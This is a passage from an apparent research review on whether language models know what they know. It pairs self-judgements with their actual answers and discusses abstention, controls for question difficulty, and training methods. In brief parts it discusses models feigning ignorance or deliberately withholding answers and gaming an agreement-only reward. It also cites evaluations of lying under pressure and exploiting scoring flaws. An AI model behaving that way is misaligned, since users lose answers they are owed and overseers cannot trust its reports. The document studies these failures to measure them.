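The same wording affects a control that the researchers considered especially revealing. They replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 percentage points. They concluded that the presence of an extra option mattered more than its meaning. But they still asked in the rest of the prompt whether the statement was true, false or undetermined, so the models could infer what the unrelated word stood for. One model's output described using "Cerulean"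 as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Removing "undetermined" from the instructions as well would show whether models choose an extra option that has no apparent meaning.

The models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time on problems that could not be settled from the facts and 34.5% of the time on solvable ones, so they were not choosing it indiscriminately.

### Whether this applies to factual recall

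These experiments do not show how often models call facts unknown when they can recall them. The logic problems supply all the facts, so a model can fail only through poor deduction. The models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, which they would not usually do in a paired test. They abstained more often as the number of steps grew, possibly because their reasoning stopped before it reached an answer.

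The exact rates may not apply to the public versions of the models either. Ling and colleagues disclose that the models they tested, which a partner company ran on its own computers, performed very differently from the public versions.

The study also included multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge, from school science, academic subjects and medicine. Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option had little effect on these. On MMLU, the academic set, GPT-5.4 nano chose "Unknown" only 2.4% of the time and answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, so answering without knowing was a more common problem there than choosing "Unknown" needlessly.

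Results from Park and colleagues allow a rough version of the removal experiment for factual recall. They ran TriviaQA with a direct prompt and, in separate conversations, with a prompt that allowed the reply "I don't know". The last column below is calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Accuracy with the plain prompt | Accuracy with "I don't know" allowed | Replied "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
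| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.9% | 38.2% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 49.5% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.0% | 54.5% | 30% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 46.8% | 48.8% | 22% |

Qwen2.5 14B lost about 48 correct answers for every 100 times it replied "I don't know". Guessing is unlikely to explain many of these, because the questions had no answer options. Permission to abstain seems to have suppressed answers this model could have recalled.

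The 3- and 7-billion-parameter models had the opposite result. The 3-billion model lost about 1 correct answer per 100 abstentions and the 7-billion model about 9, although 33% and 41% of the questions they called unknown in reply to the meta question were omissions. They were much better at abstaining from the right questions than at saying in advance which ones they knew. Many of their omissions therefore seem to come from the meta question rather than from a general tendency to deny knowledge.

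These are net changes, so gains on some questions may offset losses on others. The older Qwen1.5 14B became slightly more accurate when allowed to abstain, so the new prompt must also have improved some of its answers. A tester can avoid this uncertainty by checking the model's plain-prompt answer to each question it abstained on.

### Lucky guesses

A model may have no idea of an answer but happen to guess it. If the chance of a correct guess is g, the correction is:

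known share = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

A guess is most likely to be correct when there are few plausible answers. For the question about brown, fibrous coal, a model that could name four types of coal, including lignite, would have a 25% chance of choosing lignite at random. On most trivia questions the chance is much smaller. If Llama correctly guessed 10% of the answers it did not know, its 52% accuracy on "unknown" questions would still imply that it knew the answers to about 47% of them.

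Even when questions come with answer options, lucky guesses do not always explain many of the correct answers. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions with four options. The scores in Park and colleagues' paper imply that Qwen2.5 3B called about two-thirds of these questions unknown and answered about 77% of those correctly. If the model had a 25% chance of guessing correctly when it did not know the answer, it would still have known the answers to about 69% of the questions it called unknown.

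Repeating the question and shuffling any options will expose most random guesses. But if a question has one obvious default answer, the model may make the same lucky guess every time, so the tester should also ask a similar question to which that default is wrong. For example, if the model correctly answered "lignite" to the first question but also gives that answer when asked for a hard, shiny type of coal, it probably guessed the first time.

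### A cautious threshold

The model may have a good idea of the answer but not be sure of it, and Park and colleagues' meta prompt required it to be sure before answering "Yes".

If caution is the explanation, models should be very accurate on the few questions that get a "Yes". Claude and Qwen2.5 14B fit this pattern, with 96% and about 87% accuracy on those questions, respectively. For these models, many omissions may be questions the model was fairly likely, but not certain, to answer correctly.

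Llama and Gemma replied "Yes" to fewer than one question in five, as a very cautious model would, but answered only 61% and 48% of those questions correctly. Their high rate of "No" replies seems to reflect a general response bias with little connection to the individual question, rather than caution.

The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" can also help test whether the threshold is the only problem. If it is, lowering it should turn omissions into "Yes" replies while leaving most of the wrongly answered questions at "No". Lowering the threshold would probably help Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose type-2 d′ was only 0.20 but whose probabilities had an AUROC of 0.67, which means they contained more information about its accuracy than its replies did. It would help Qwen2.5 3B less, because that model gave many of its highest "Yes" probabilities to questions it answered wrongly.

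If the probabilities are unavailable, the tester can compare results from the protocol's two versions of the meta prompt. Omissions that disappear under the less strict version were due to caution.

### An invitation to abstain

Every meta question lets the model answer "No", and its wording may encourage that answer even when the model can answer the underlying question correctly. Instructions such as "If you don't know the answer or are uncertain, just return 'No'" describe ignorance in more detail than knowledge, and may lead the model to follow training examples in which declining to answer was the safe choice.

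Translating the prompts can greatly change how often a model calls questions unknown. Park and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 1.5B the same questions in Chinese, Spanish and Korean, with translated versions of the direct and meta prompts. The published scores imply that it replied "No" to about 7% of the questions in Chinese, 15% in Spanish and 74% in Korean. It answered fewer than 10% correctly in each language, so differences in its knowledge cannot explain most of this variation. The 3-billion-parameter model's rates followed the same order, at about 24%, 36% and 97%.

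A tester can check for this within one language by asking both "Would you answer this correctly?" and "Would you answer this wrongly?" If the model is judging its knowledge, a "Yes" to one question should become a "No" to the other. If it replies "No" to both, it is biased towards the word "No". If it gives the reply that means it does not know each time, it is biased towards claiming ignorance.

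Asking for a probability removes the explicit "No", although the model may still tend to give low numbers. Another test can keep the same question but drop the sentence about uncertainty. The tester should then check which judgements changed. If the model now says "Yes" to most of the questions it had called unknown but answered correctly, and still says "No" to those it answered wrongly, the sentence was hiding useful judgements. If nearly all the replies become "Yes", the new wording has biased the model towards "Yes" instead.

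### Unstable recall

A model may recall an answer only some of the time. Suppose it answers correctly in 11 of 20 attempts. If it has been told to be sure, it can reasonably say "No" when asked whether it knows the answer. But it has a 55% chance of answering a single direct question correctly, in which case the "No" counts as an omission.

To test whether unstable recall explains the omissions, researchers can sample the model's answer to each direct question about 20 times and group the omissions by how often the model was right. If most of them come from questions that it answered correctly between 30% and 70% of the time, unstable recall is a good explanation. It cannot explain an omission on a question that the model answered correctly 19 times out of 20.

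The meta reply can also vary (see the section on stability), but this variation did not cause most of the abstentions in the logic experiment. Ling and colleagues sent the prompt three more times for each problem on which a model had chosen "Unknown", and the model chose "Unknown" all three times for 66% of the problems.

### Grading errors

A lenient grader creates false omissions, but this is unlikely to explain the main TriviaQA results. For all of Llama's omissions to be false, the grader would have had to accept 52% of the wrong answers to questions that Llama called unknown. The grader's error rate on questions about invented events was only 1.45%. Its error rate could be higher on real trivia questions, which have more near misses, but not by enough to account for so many omissions.

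The risk from grading errors is greater after a tester has filtered the results. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and only 15 omissions survive the repeated prompts. If the model repeated a few wrong answers and the grader accepted them every time, those errors could make up a large part of the final list. A person should check every surviving omission against the reference answer and at least one independent source. Checking some of the answers the grader marked wrong on questions the model called unknown would also help find omissions that the grader missed.

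### Deliberate withholding

A model might also claim ignorance because it has something to gain. A tester can investigate this by changing the stated consequences of each reply and seeing whether the "No" rate changes.

### When a wrong answer hides knowledge

A wrong answer does not prove that the model lacked the knowledge. Llama called about 41% of all TriviaQA questions unknown and then answered them wrongly. The paired test counts each of these judgements as accurate, but some of the answers may have been available to the model in another form.

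In *Inside-Out*, for example, models ranked some correct answers first but never produced them in 1,000 attempts. A tester can look for such knowledge by giving the model the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones in a new conversation. The model's earlier mistakes make good wrong options because it has already found them convincing. Suppose the model chooses the correct answer to 55 of 100 questions that it had answered wrongly. The guessing correction gives (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 40%, so the model probably recognised about 40 of the answers.

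Counting answers that a model can recognise but not produce could change the result considerably. If a model calls 600 questions unknown but answers 200 of them correctly, its omission share is 33%. If it can also recognise the answers to 100 of the 400 questions it answers wrongly, it can produce or recognise the answers to half of the questions it called unknown. But these two groups should stay separate, because a user who asks an open question benefits only if the model produces the answer.

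A model may also get a question that combines several facts wrong because it fails to put them together, even though it knows each one. Madhwal and colleagues found that one Llama model became much more accurate when the prompt supplied the steps, which suggests that this happens. To check for it with a question about which of two writers was born first, the tester can ask for each writer's date of birth in a separate conversation. If the model gives both dates correctly but names the wrong writer, it had the facts and failed to compare them.

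The same checks are useful when the model replies "Yes" and then answers wrongly. It may lack the fact it claimed to know, or it may have the fact and have failed to use it. Both cases count as illusions under the paired test's rule because the separate answer was wrong. But a model that lacks the fact needs to search for it or decline to answer, while one that has the fact may need only a clearer question or an extra step.

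## Whether agreement shows self-knowledge

As Kadavath and colleagues recognised, a model's judgements may reflect only how hard questions are in general. A model will probably be right if it answers "Yes" when asked whether it knows the capital of France and "No" when asked whether it knows who was mayor of a small French town in 1911. But a person could make both predictions without knowing which model was being tested.

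Language models also tend to get the same questions right and wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A model that had no self-knowledge but perfectly predicted another model's results would therefore reach about 80% raw agreement on the factual questions. Park and colleagues' figure for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA was only about 62%.

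### Whether general difficulty counts

There is a reasonable case for calling such judgements self-knowledge. A person who has never studied chemistry can decline a question about reaction mechanisms without searching her memory, and most people would say she knows her limits. A model that judges by difficulty also needs a rough estimate of its own ability, since a strong model should reply "Yes" to many questions that a weak one should not. Someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer may not care how the model made the judgement.

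The argument against counting judgements of general difficulty as self-knowledge is that self-knowledge should depend on what the particular model knows. If two equally capable models know different facts, their judgements should differ on those facts, but judgements based on general difficulty would be the same for both. Such judgements would also fail where users most need them. For example, a model trained on one hospital's procedures could answer questions that look impossible to outsiders, but if it judged by general difficulty, it would call them unknown. The same problem arises when training changes what a model knows (see the next section).

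The case against treating agreement as self-knowledge is stronger for a paired test, which concerns the model's own answer to a particular question. The term "self-knowledge" is clearest when reserved for judgements that predict the model's answers better than general difficulty does. Judgements that don't meet this standard can still be accurate and useful.

### Comparing the model with other models

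A tester can check whether a model's judgements reflect only general difficulty by giving the same paired prompts to a second model of similar accuracy. Suppose models A and B each correctly answer 100 questions that the other gets wrong. If A's judgements reflect only general difficulty, A should reply "Yes" about equally often to both groups. If A replies "Yes" to 65 of the questions that only A got right and 45 of those that only B got right, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 34. If this difference reflects self-knowledge, B's judgements should show the opposite pattern. If B also replies "Yes" more often to the questions that only A got right, those questions may just look easier.

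Kadavath and colleagues compared two models using the same logic and found small differences in the expected direction. More recent evidence on stated confidence is less favourable to self-knowledge. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) reports that a model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as it predicts that model's own.

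Ashuach and colleagues looked for the information inside the models instead. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it processes a question, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They then trained other probes to make the same prediction from a different model's activity. Across all the questions, probes trained on the model's own activity predicted its correctness little or no better than those trained on another model's.

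The result changed when Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes that read the model's own activity did about 5% better than probes that read the other model's, for all three models and all three factual question sets. They had no such advantage in mathematics. The researchers suggest that factual answers depend on what each model has stored, which another model's activity cannot reveal.

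Choosing questions on which the models disagree puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model will succeed now leads the probe to the wrong prediction. This could happen only if that model's activity contained information about its own success, so the result would still be evidence of model-specific information. But the advantage of a model's own probe is small, and a probe's success does not show that the model uses the information when it answers a meta question.

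### Asking models to describe themselves

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models that describe their own behaviour are really describing themselves. Their nine evaluations covered behaviour such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. The study's 12 entries came from six companies and included three leading models, each run with and without reasoning.

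Each evaluation measured how often a model behaved in a certain way under different conditions. In the pushback evaluation, for example, the conditions were academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when challenged in each one. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and a correlation of 0 means that the two had no linear relationship.

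| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model describes AI systems in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model predicts its own behaviour after seeing its results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, sees those results and makes the prediction | 0.28 |
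| The model predicts its own behaviour after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model predicts what capable AI agents in general would do on those questions | 0.28 |
| Average of the other models' predictions about themselves on those questions | 0.35 |
| Average of the other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking about the model itself (0.24) was no better than asking about AI systems in general (0.28). The difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign of an advantage from self-knowledge. The 0.35 from averaging several models' predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging cancels out some of their errors. A fairer comparison matched each model's predictions with every model's behaviour, one at a time. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

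The researchers also checked whether the behaviour was predictable. They estimated the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the measurement noise, and removed cases where the behaviour was too noisy or barely varied. They used one part of the data to choose the prompts and another to calculate the main results.

A small model-specific signal may remain. After the researchers removed what the other models' behaviour could predict, the self-predictions based on the exact questions still correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). Blandfort and Pawar caution that this correlation could also come from reading the questions well in a way that the other models' average behaviour did not capture.

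These results apply only partly to single factual questions. In some of the weak self-reports, the model almost always denied bad behaviour, and a constant prediction scored zero. When the model had only a description of the situation, it predicted a rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower if the question named the model rather than AI systems in general. There is less reason to expect such denials when a model is asked whether it knows a piece of trivia.

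The evaluation closest to a paired test asked models how well they would do in different academic subjects. The researchers estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation in the results was specific to a model, so failing to find self-knowledge here is weak evidence that models lack it. The models also did not fully use the difficulty that subjects shared across models. Their predictions based on the exact questions correlated at 0.43 with their results, while the other models' average results correlated at 0.83.

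A success rate across many questions also differs from the answer to one question. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may represent information about a single reply while it processes the prompt, but that no single pass through the model represents a rate across many situations. Their results are therefore compatible with the small factual advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found.

A tester can easily apply the same control by adding a third prompt that replaces "Do you know the answer?" with "Would a typical AI model know the answer?" and keeps the rest of the wording the same. If the replies to both prompts predict the model's answers equally well, the original judgements are not evidence of self-knowledge.

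### Information that models do not report

*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) found information about individual models' weaknesses that was mostly missing from the models' statements. The researchers asked models that process images to predict their accuracy on different kinds of visual task, such as counting objects and reading text. The open models' predictions identified the harder of two kinds of task only 52% of the time, while the average accuracy of other models identified it 94% of the time.

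The researchers then removed the part of each model's accuracy that the other models' average could explain, leaving its particular strengths and weaknesses. They adjusted the model's predictions in the same way, and the correlation between the two was 0.12 on average, with an interval that included zero. But when each model answered five questions of each kind, the average probability it gave to its own replies had a correlation of 0.26 with its particular strengths and weaknesses. For other models' probabilities on the same questions, the correlation was about zero.

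Asking the models to state their confidence right after each answer brought the correlation back down to 0.13. Kim and Moon conclude that the models have information about their weaknesses but cannot yet put it into words. These results concern kinds of task, and the answer probability is available only after the model answers. A paired test of factual questions could similarly check whether the probability of the direct answer predicts correctness better than the reply to the meta question does.

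### Changing the cues

A judgement can also be wrong because it follows cues that usually accompany knowledge. Koriat (1993) proposed that people infer a feeling of knowing from whatever comes to mind, rather than reading it directly from memory, and that the feeling grows with the amount and intensity of that information. For example, someone trying to remember an author's name might recall the book's cover, its film adaptation and the author's first initial. They may feel sure they know the name even if the initial is wrong.

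On this account, a judgement based on cues can still count as self-knowledge, since people rely on cues too. Whether it does depends on the source of the cues. The initial that came to mind comes from the person's own memory, but anyone can see that a question is long or mentions a famous person.

Fu and colleagues tested the effect of cues on a modified version of Qwen2.5 7B. They had added a set of weights, which they call a feeling-of-knowing channel, to estimate whether the model could answer a question. They trained the channel on examples labelled by whether the model's answer was correct. Its score ranges from 0 ("cannot answer") to 1 ("can answer").

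The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 TriviaQA questions and kept the 1,149 on which all 16 were wrong. They measured how often the model repeated its most common wrong answer.

| Share of the 16 answers that were the same | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 840 | 0.41 |
| 20–40% | 178 | 0.49 |
| 40–60% | 71 | 0.57 |
| 60–80% | 29 | 0.59 |
| Over 80% | 31 | 0.81 |

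The score tended to rise with the consistency of the model's wrong answers, although the rank correlation was modest (ρ = 0.24). When the model nearly always gave the same wrong answer, the channel usually indicated that the model could answer. So the score seems to reflect how strongly the model favours an answer, as well as whether that answer is right. The score would then depend partly on something about this model, but general difficulty could still contribute, since some questions have an obvious wrong answer that many models would repeat.

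In a second experiment, the researchers put short pieces of text before 1,460 questions, leaving out any text that contained the correct answer.

| Text before the question | Average score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 43.6% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

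The average score was 0.49 higher with related words than with unrelated ones. Most of this gap came from unrelated words lowering the score; related words raised it by only 0.075 compared with the question alone. Related words also helped the model answer, so this comparison did not hold its knowledge completely fixed.

The incorrect sentences are better evidence. They produced the highest scores and the lowest accuracy, as Koriat's account would predict if any relevant information counted as a sign of knowing the answer. The low scores after unrelated words are harder to interpret, because the odd combination of words and question may have led the channel to output "No".

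The parallel with people is only suggestive. Fu and colleagues did not run the same tests on the model without the trained channel, so they cannot tell whether the training created this sensitivity to cues or the model already had it. They also say that their training method does not reproduce the process Koriat described. A tester could put the same kinds of text before both the direct and the meta questions given to a model without this training. If the "Yes" rate changed much more than the accuracy, the judgements would depend on cues in the prompt.

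### Making the judgement count

A model that outputs "I don't know" may be repeating a phrase from its training. To get around this, researchers can give the model a decision to make and check whether the decision reflects its knowledge. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) does this with the Delegate Game, which adapts an idea from studies where animals can skip trials when they are uncertain.

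The model first answers the questions in a separate baseline test. In the game, it can answer each question or pass it to a teammate, and its goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt includes a record of earlier questions showing how often the teammate was right. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 60% and otherwise pass. The game therefore sets a clear threshold for answering, which the question "Do you know the answer?" does not.

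Ackerman tested 17 models on four sets of questions: GPQA, which has multiple-choice science questions; SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers; and a version of each in the other's format. To find out whether models relied on how hard the questions looked, Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, type of answer, question length and, on GPQA, human ratings of difficulty. Ackerman also controlled for some models' estimates of what percentage of college-educated people would know each answer.

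After these controls, many models' decisions to answer or pass were still related to whether they had answered correctly in the baseline test, but few models showed a clear relationship on all four question sets. The highest correlation was 0.3. A model that got half the questions right and passed on half would have this correlation if it answered 65% of the questions it could get right and 35% of those it could not.

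Correctness is a rough measure of confidence, because a model can be confidently wrong. For models whose probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured uncertainty by how evenly the probability was spread across the answer options in the baseline test. The correlation between this uncertainty and the decision to pass reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

The models also relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted their decisions did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models passed more often on factual questions that asked for a number, although they had done better than average on those in the baseline test. This is hard to reconcile with a purely self-based judgement, and shows that a model can be wrong about which questions are difficult.

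Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team do better than it would have by always answering or always passing, with gains of 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. The other models failed partly because of response bias. Some rarely passed a question even when their teammate had a perfect record, while others passed too often. An interim report on the project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, found much the same pattern when models had no teammate and could simply skip questions, so misjudging the teammate does not explain it.

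Nearly 30% of the answers that models chose to give in the game also differed from their baseline answers, which would weaken any relationship between their decisions and their baseline results. Ackerman excluded short-answer questions that a model had declined to answer in the baseline test, which probably removed some of the clearest cases of not knowing.

The game makes it less likely that a model is just repeating a phrase, but it does not fully rule out general difficulty as the explanation for the agreement. The controls covered visible features of the questions and estimates of how hard they are for people, but not other models' results on the same questions. Adding those results would make the test much stronger.

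Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, is harder to pass by judging difficulty. The model sees a question from the baseline test, learns that its previous answer was wrong but not what that answer was, and must give a different one. It cannot work out which answer to avoid just from knowing that the question is hard. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in this game with how often they changed them when told only that the previous response had been lost.

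Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so on both question sets in a way that random choice, picking an implausible option or adding noise could not explain. The best results were about half of what perfect self-prediction would produce. A model could still have some success by avoiding the answer most models would give, so this test also needs a comparison with other models' answers.

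### When "I don't know" is a convention

A study of small models shows that expressions of doubt can come from the style of the training text. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 318 million parameters only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. They did not then train it to answer questions or admit ignorance.

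The model's probabilities distinguished real from invented history. Perplexity is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. It averaged 31 for 92 descriptions of real events, 75 for invented events and 133 for real events with a fictional action added, such as a famous poet presenting the art of flying.

The model expressed doubt more often when replying to familiar kinds of question (8.3% of replies) than to unfamiliar ones (3.5%). Chen and colleagues attribute this to a convention in the training text, where officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer. The model seems to have learned to use the phrase where people usually write it, rather than when it lacks an answer.

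The difference between 8.3% and 3.5% is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.023 suggests. It comes from seven stages of a single training run, which are not independent, and the researchers call it only suggestive. The familiar and unfamiliar questions also differed in form, which could have affected how much the model hedged, regardless of what it knew.

Chen and colleagues tested eight small models, with up to 1.56 billion parameters, in Classical Chinese, English and Japanese. Six distinguished real from invented events, but none used expressions of doubt to mark what it did not know. The researchers conclude that models need explicit training to say "I don't know" appropriately. Their experiments support this for small models without such training, but cannot show that it holds for much larger ones.

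In a paired test, a model might say "No" because of the question's style. A tester can replace "Yes" and "No" with arbitrary labels, such as "A" for knowing the answer and "B" for not knowing it, and swap the labels halfway through. If the judgements stay the same after the swap, a habit of using one word cannot explain them.

### What each test rules out

| Test | Result that would support self-knowledge | Explanation it rules out | Explanation that remains |
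|---|---|---|---|
| Compare models on questions where their results differ | Each model says "Yes" more often to the questions that only it got right | Difficulty shared by both models | The model knows which topics it is good at, but not whether it knows this fact |
| Ask about a typical AI model instead | The original meta question predicts the model's answers better | A general idea of what AI models know | The word "you" changes the model's threshold or style of reply |
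| Add misleading related text | The "Yes" rate changes only as much as the accuracy does | Judging by the amount of relevant text in the prompt | General difficulty |
| Let the model answer or pass | Its choices match its baseline results after controls | Repeating a phrase about not knowing | Difficulty shared with other models, unless the tester controls for it |
| Replace "Yes" and "No" with arbitrary labels | The judgements stay the same | A habit of using one of the words | General difficulty and misleading cues |

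The comparison between models is the best test to start with because it directly tests the general-difficulty explanation and needs only a second model and the same prompts. The test is more demanding if the questions cover topics on which both models do equally well, since a model then can't pass just by knowing which subjects it is strongest in.

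## What training does to the match

Training lets a researcher change one side of the paired test and see whether the other changes too. If a model's judgements depend on what it currently knows, teaching it new facts should turn some of its "No" replies into "Yes". If the judgements come from habits it learned earlier, they will lag behind its answers.

### Teaching new facts

Fu and colleagues ran this experiment on seven open models. They fine-tuned each one on factual questions and answers, with no training on the meta question, and compared its answers and judgements before and after. The last two columns show the share of correctly answered questions that the model labelled unknown and the share of wrongly answered questions that it labelled known.

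| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of the judgement | Correct but called unknown | Wrong but claimed as known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 → 0.503 | 85% → 98% | 28% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 → 0.494 | 38% → 36% | 56% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 → 0.519 | 68% → 86% | 8% → 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 → 0.682 | 20% → 39% | 51% → 36% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 → 0.766 | 19% → 15% | 50% → 59% |
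| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 → 0.793 | 8% → 8% | 62% → 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 → 0.634 | 16% → 25% | 81% → 70% |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, but AUROC fell in six. The fall means little for the two smallest models, which were already close to the chance level of 0.5. The clearest case is Qwen2.5 3B, whose accuracy rose by 12 percentage points while its AUROC fell by 0.220, almost to chance. After training, it replied "Yes" to 14% of the questions it got right and 18% of those it got wrong.

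After fine-tuning on answers, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models labelled more of their correct answers unknown, as they would if their judgements had lagged behind their new knowledge. The two largest Qwen models instead labelled more of their wrong answers known. Fine-tuning may have trained them to treat every question as one they can answer.

The damage also depends on how the researchers train the model. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 5,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on 1,000 others. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 87% on the training questions but fell from 67% to 55% on the new ones, where its AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.519. AUROC also fell in three further runs with somewhat different settings, but the size of the fall varied, and the average AUROC across those runs was 0.627.

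They also tried MEMIT, which edits facts directly into a model's weights. Accuracy on 200 edited facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, but AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553. This is weak evidence, because the model had answered only seven of those questions correctly before the edit, too few for a reliable pre-edit AUROC.

By contrast, when the researchers trained only the judgement, teaching the models to reply "Yes" or "No" according to whether their own answers were correct, AUROC rose in all seven models and accuracy hardly changed in most of them. The exception was Qwen2.5 0.5B, which lost 14 of its 20 percentage points of accuracy. In another run, a Llama model's AUROC reached 0.836, but the model could then answer only 8.6% of the questions. An improved match is therefore worth little unless the tester also checks that the model has kept its knowledge.

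### Where the judgement forms

Fu and colleagues used causal tracing to look for the judgement inside the model. They corrupted the model's representation of the question's subject, then restored the original activity one layer of the model at a time and measured how much each restoration brought back the original "Yes" or "No".

Restoration worked best about two-thirds of the way through the layers in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Earlier research had placed the recall of facts about one-third of the way through. The weights changed in a similar pattern. In Qwen2.5 7B, training on facts mostly altered the early and middle layers, while training on judgements mostly altered the late ones. If separate parts of the model handle the two tasks, that would help explain how training could change one without changing the other.

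The one-third figure comes from a study of other models with other prompts, which weakens the comparison. A late peak may also show only where the model prepares its reply. Fu and colleagues partly addressed this by rewording the meta question and replacing "Yes" and "No" with numbers or letters. On the same 40 examples, the peak stayed at layer 20 or 21 of 28, so it does not depend on those two words. But every version still requires the model to choose between two replies. Running the same procedure on an unrelated yes/no question, such as whether a sentence is in French, would show whether the late layers do anything specific to judgements about knowledge.

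The location also does not show that the judgement is accurate. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the late signal appeared both when the judgement was right and when it was wrong, although the researchers had only one to three examples of each kind. They caution that the location depends on the prompt and the method, and that it does not establish a separate mechanism like the one psychologists propose for people.

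### Training the judgement as knowledge changes

One way to repair the match is to train the judgement on several versions of the model, each with different knowledge. Fu and colleagues began by teaching Qwen2.5 7B new facts with as little disruption as possible. They sampled the model's own answers, replaced only the wrong part of each one and trained the model only on the answer. They saved copies of the model during this training.

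The researchers then trained the feeling-of-knowing channel, the added weights used in the cue experiments, on every saved copy. The correct label for a question depended on the copy, so memorising one label per question would not work. For example, if an early copy did not know who wrote a certain novel and a later one did, the label was "No" for the early copy and "Yes" for the later one.

On the 1,000 held-out questions, AUROC was 0.688 in the original model, 0.603 after training on the new facts and 0.770 after the judgement training. Accuracy at the same three stages was 67%, 68% and 70%. AUROC averaged 0.777 over four runs of the procedure, so the improvement did not depend on one lucky run. A final stage, in which the model also writes out reasoning, raised AUROC to 0.809.

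It is less clear how much the successive copies contribute. In the seven-model experiment, training the judgement once, after the new facts, raised AUROC above its original level in every model. EliCal, an existing method, also reached 0.810 on a model that had learned no new facts, though its accuracy fell to 62%. The evidence for retraining the judgement after an update is stronger than the evidence for using successive copies to do it.

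Fu and colleagues showed why retraining matters by dividing the 5,000 questions into three batches and teaching the model one batch at a time. They trained one set of judgement weights after the first batch and then left it unchanged, but retrained another set after every batch.

| After batch | AUROC, unchanged judgement | AUROC, retrained judgement | Wrong answers claimed as known, unchanged | Wrong answers claimed as known, retrained |
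|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.800 | 69% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.754 | 0.797 | 75% | 20% |

After three batches, the unchanged judgement still ranked the questions fairly well, but it answered "Yes" far too often. A user who saw only the replies would have noticed a much larger decline than the drop in AUROC. Fu and colleagues do not report omissions for this test, so the retrained judgement may have avoided illusions partly by answering "No" more often.

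### Rewarding answers and judgements together

Park and colleagues trained both sides of the paired test at once. Their method, Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA), makes 32 copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. Each copy answers the direct and meta questions for 256 TriviaQA items, in separate conversations, and receives a score. The method then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below average. Park and colleagues repeated this 750 times.

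The score depends on whether the direct answer is correct and whether the meta reply agrees with that result.

| Direct answer | Meta reply | ESMA reward | Reward for agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Yes" | 2 | 1 |
| Correct | "No" | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | "No" | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | "Yes" | 0 | 0 |

If the reward were for agreement alone, a model could get the maximum score by answering every question wrongly and always claiming ignorance. Suppose it correctly answers that lignite is the brown, fibrous coal but replies "No" to the meta question. With an agreement-only reward it would score 0, and it could raise that to 1 by answering wrongly. Under the ESMA reward it scores 1 in either case, so it gains nothing by answering wrongly, and it can score 2 by keeping the correct answer and changing the "No" to "Yes".

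The average ESMA reward is accuracy plus raw agreement. A model that feigned ignorance on everything would score 0 + 1 = 1. The original Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 0.43 + 0.53 = 0.96, so feigning ignorance would have slightly raised its score. After training, the model scored 0.42 + 0.69 = 1.11, which is higher than it would have scored by feigning ignorance.

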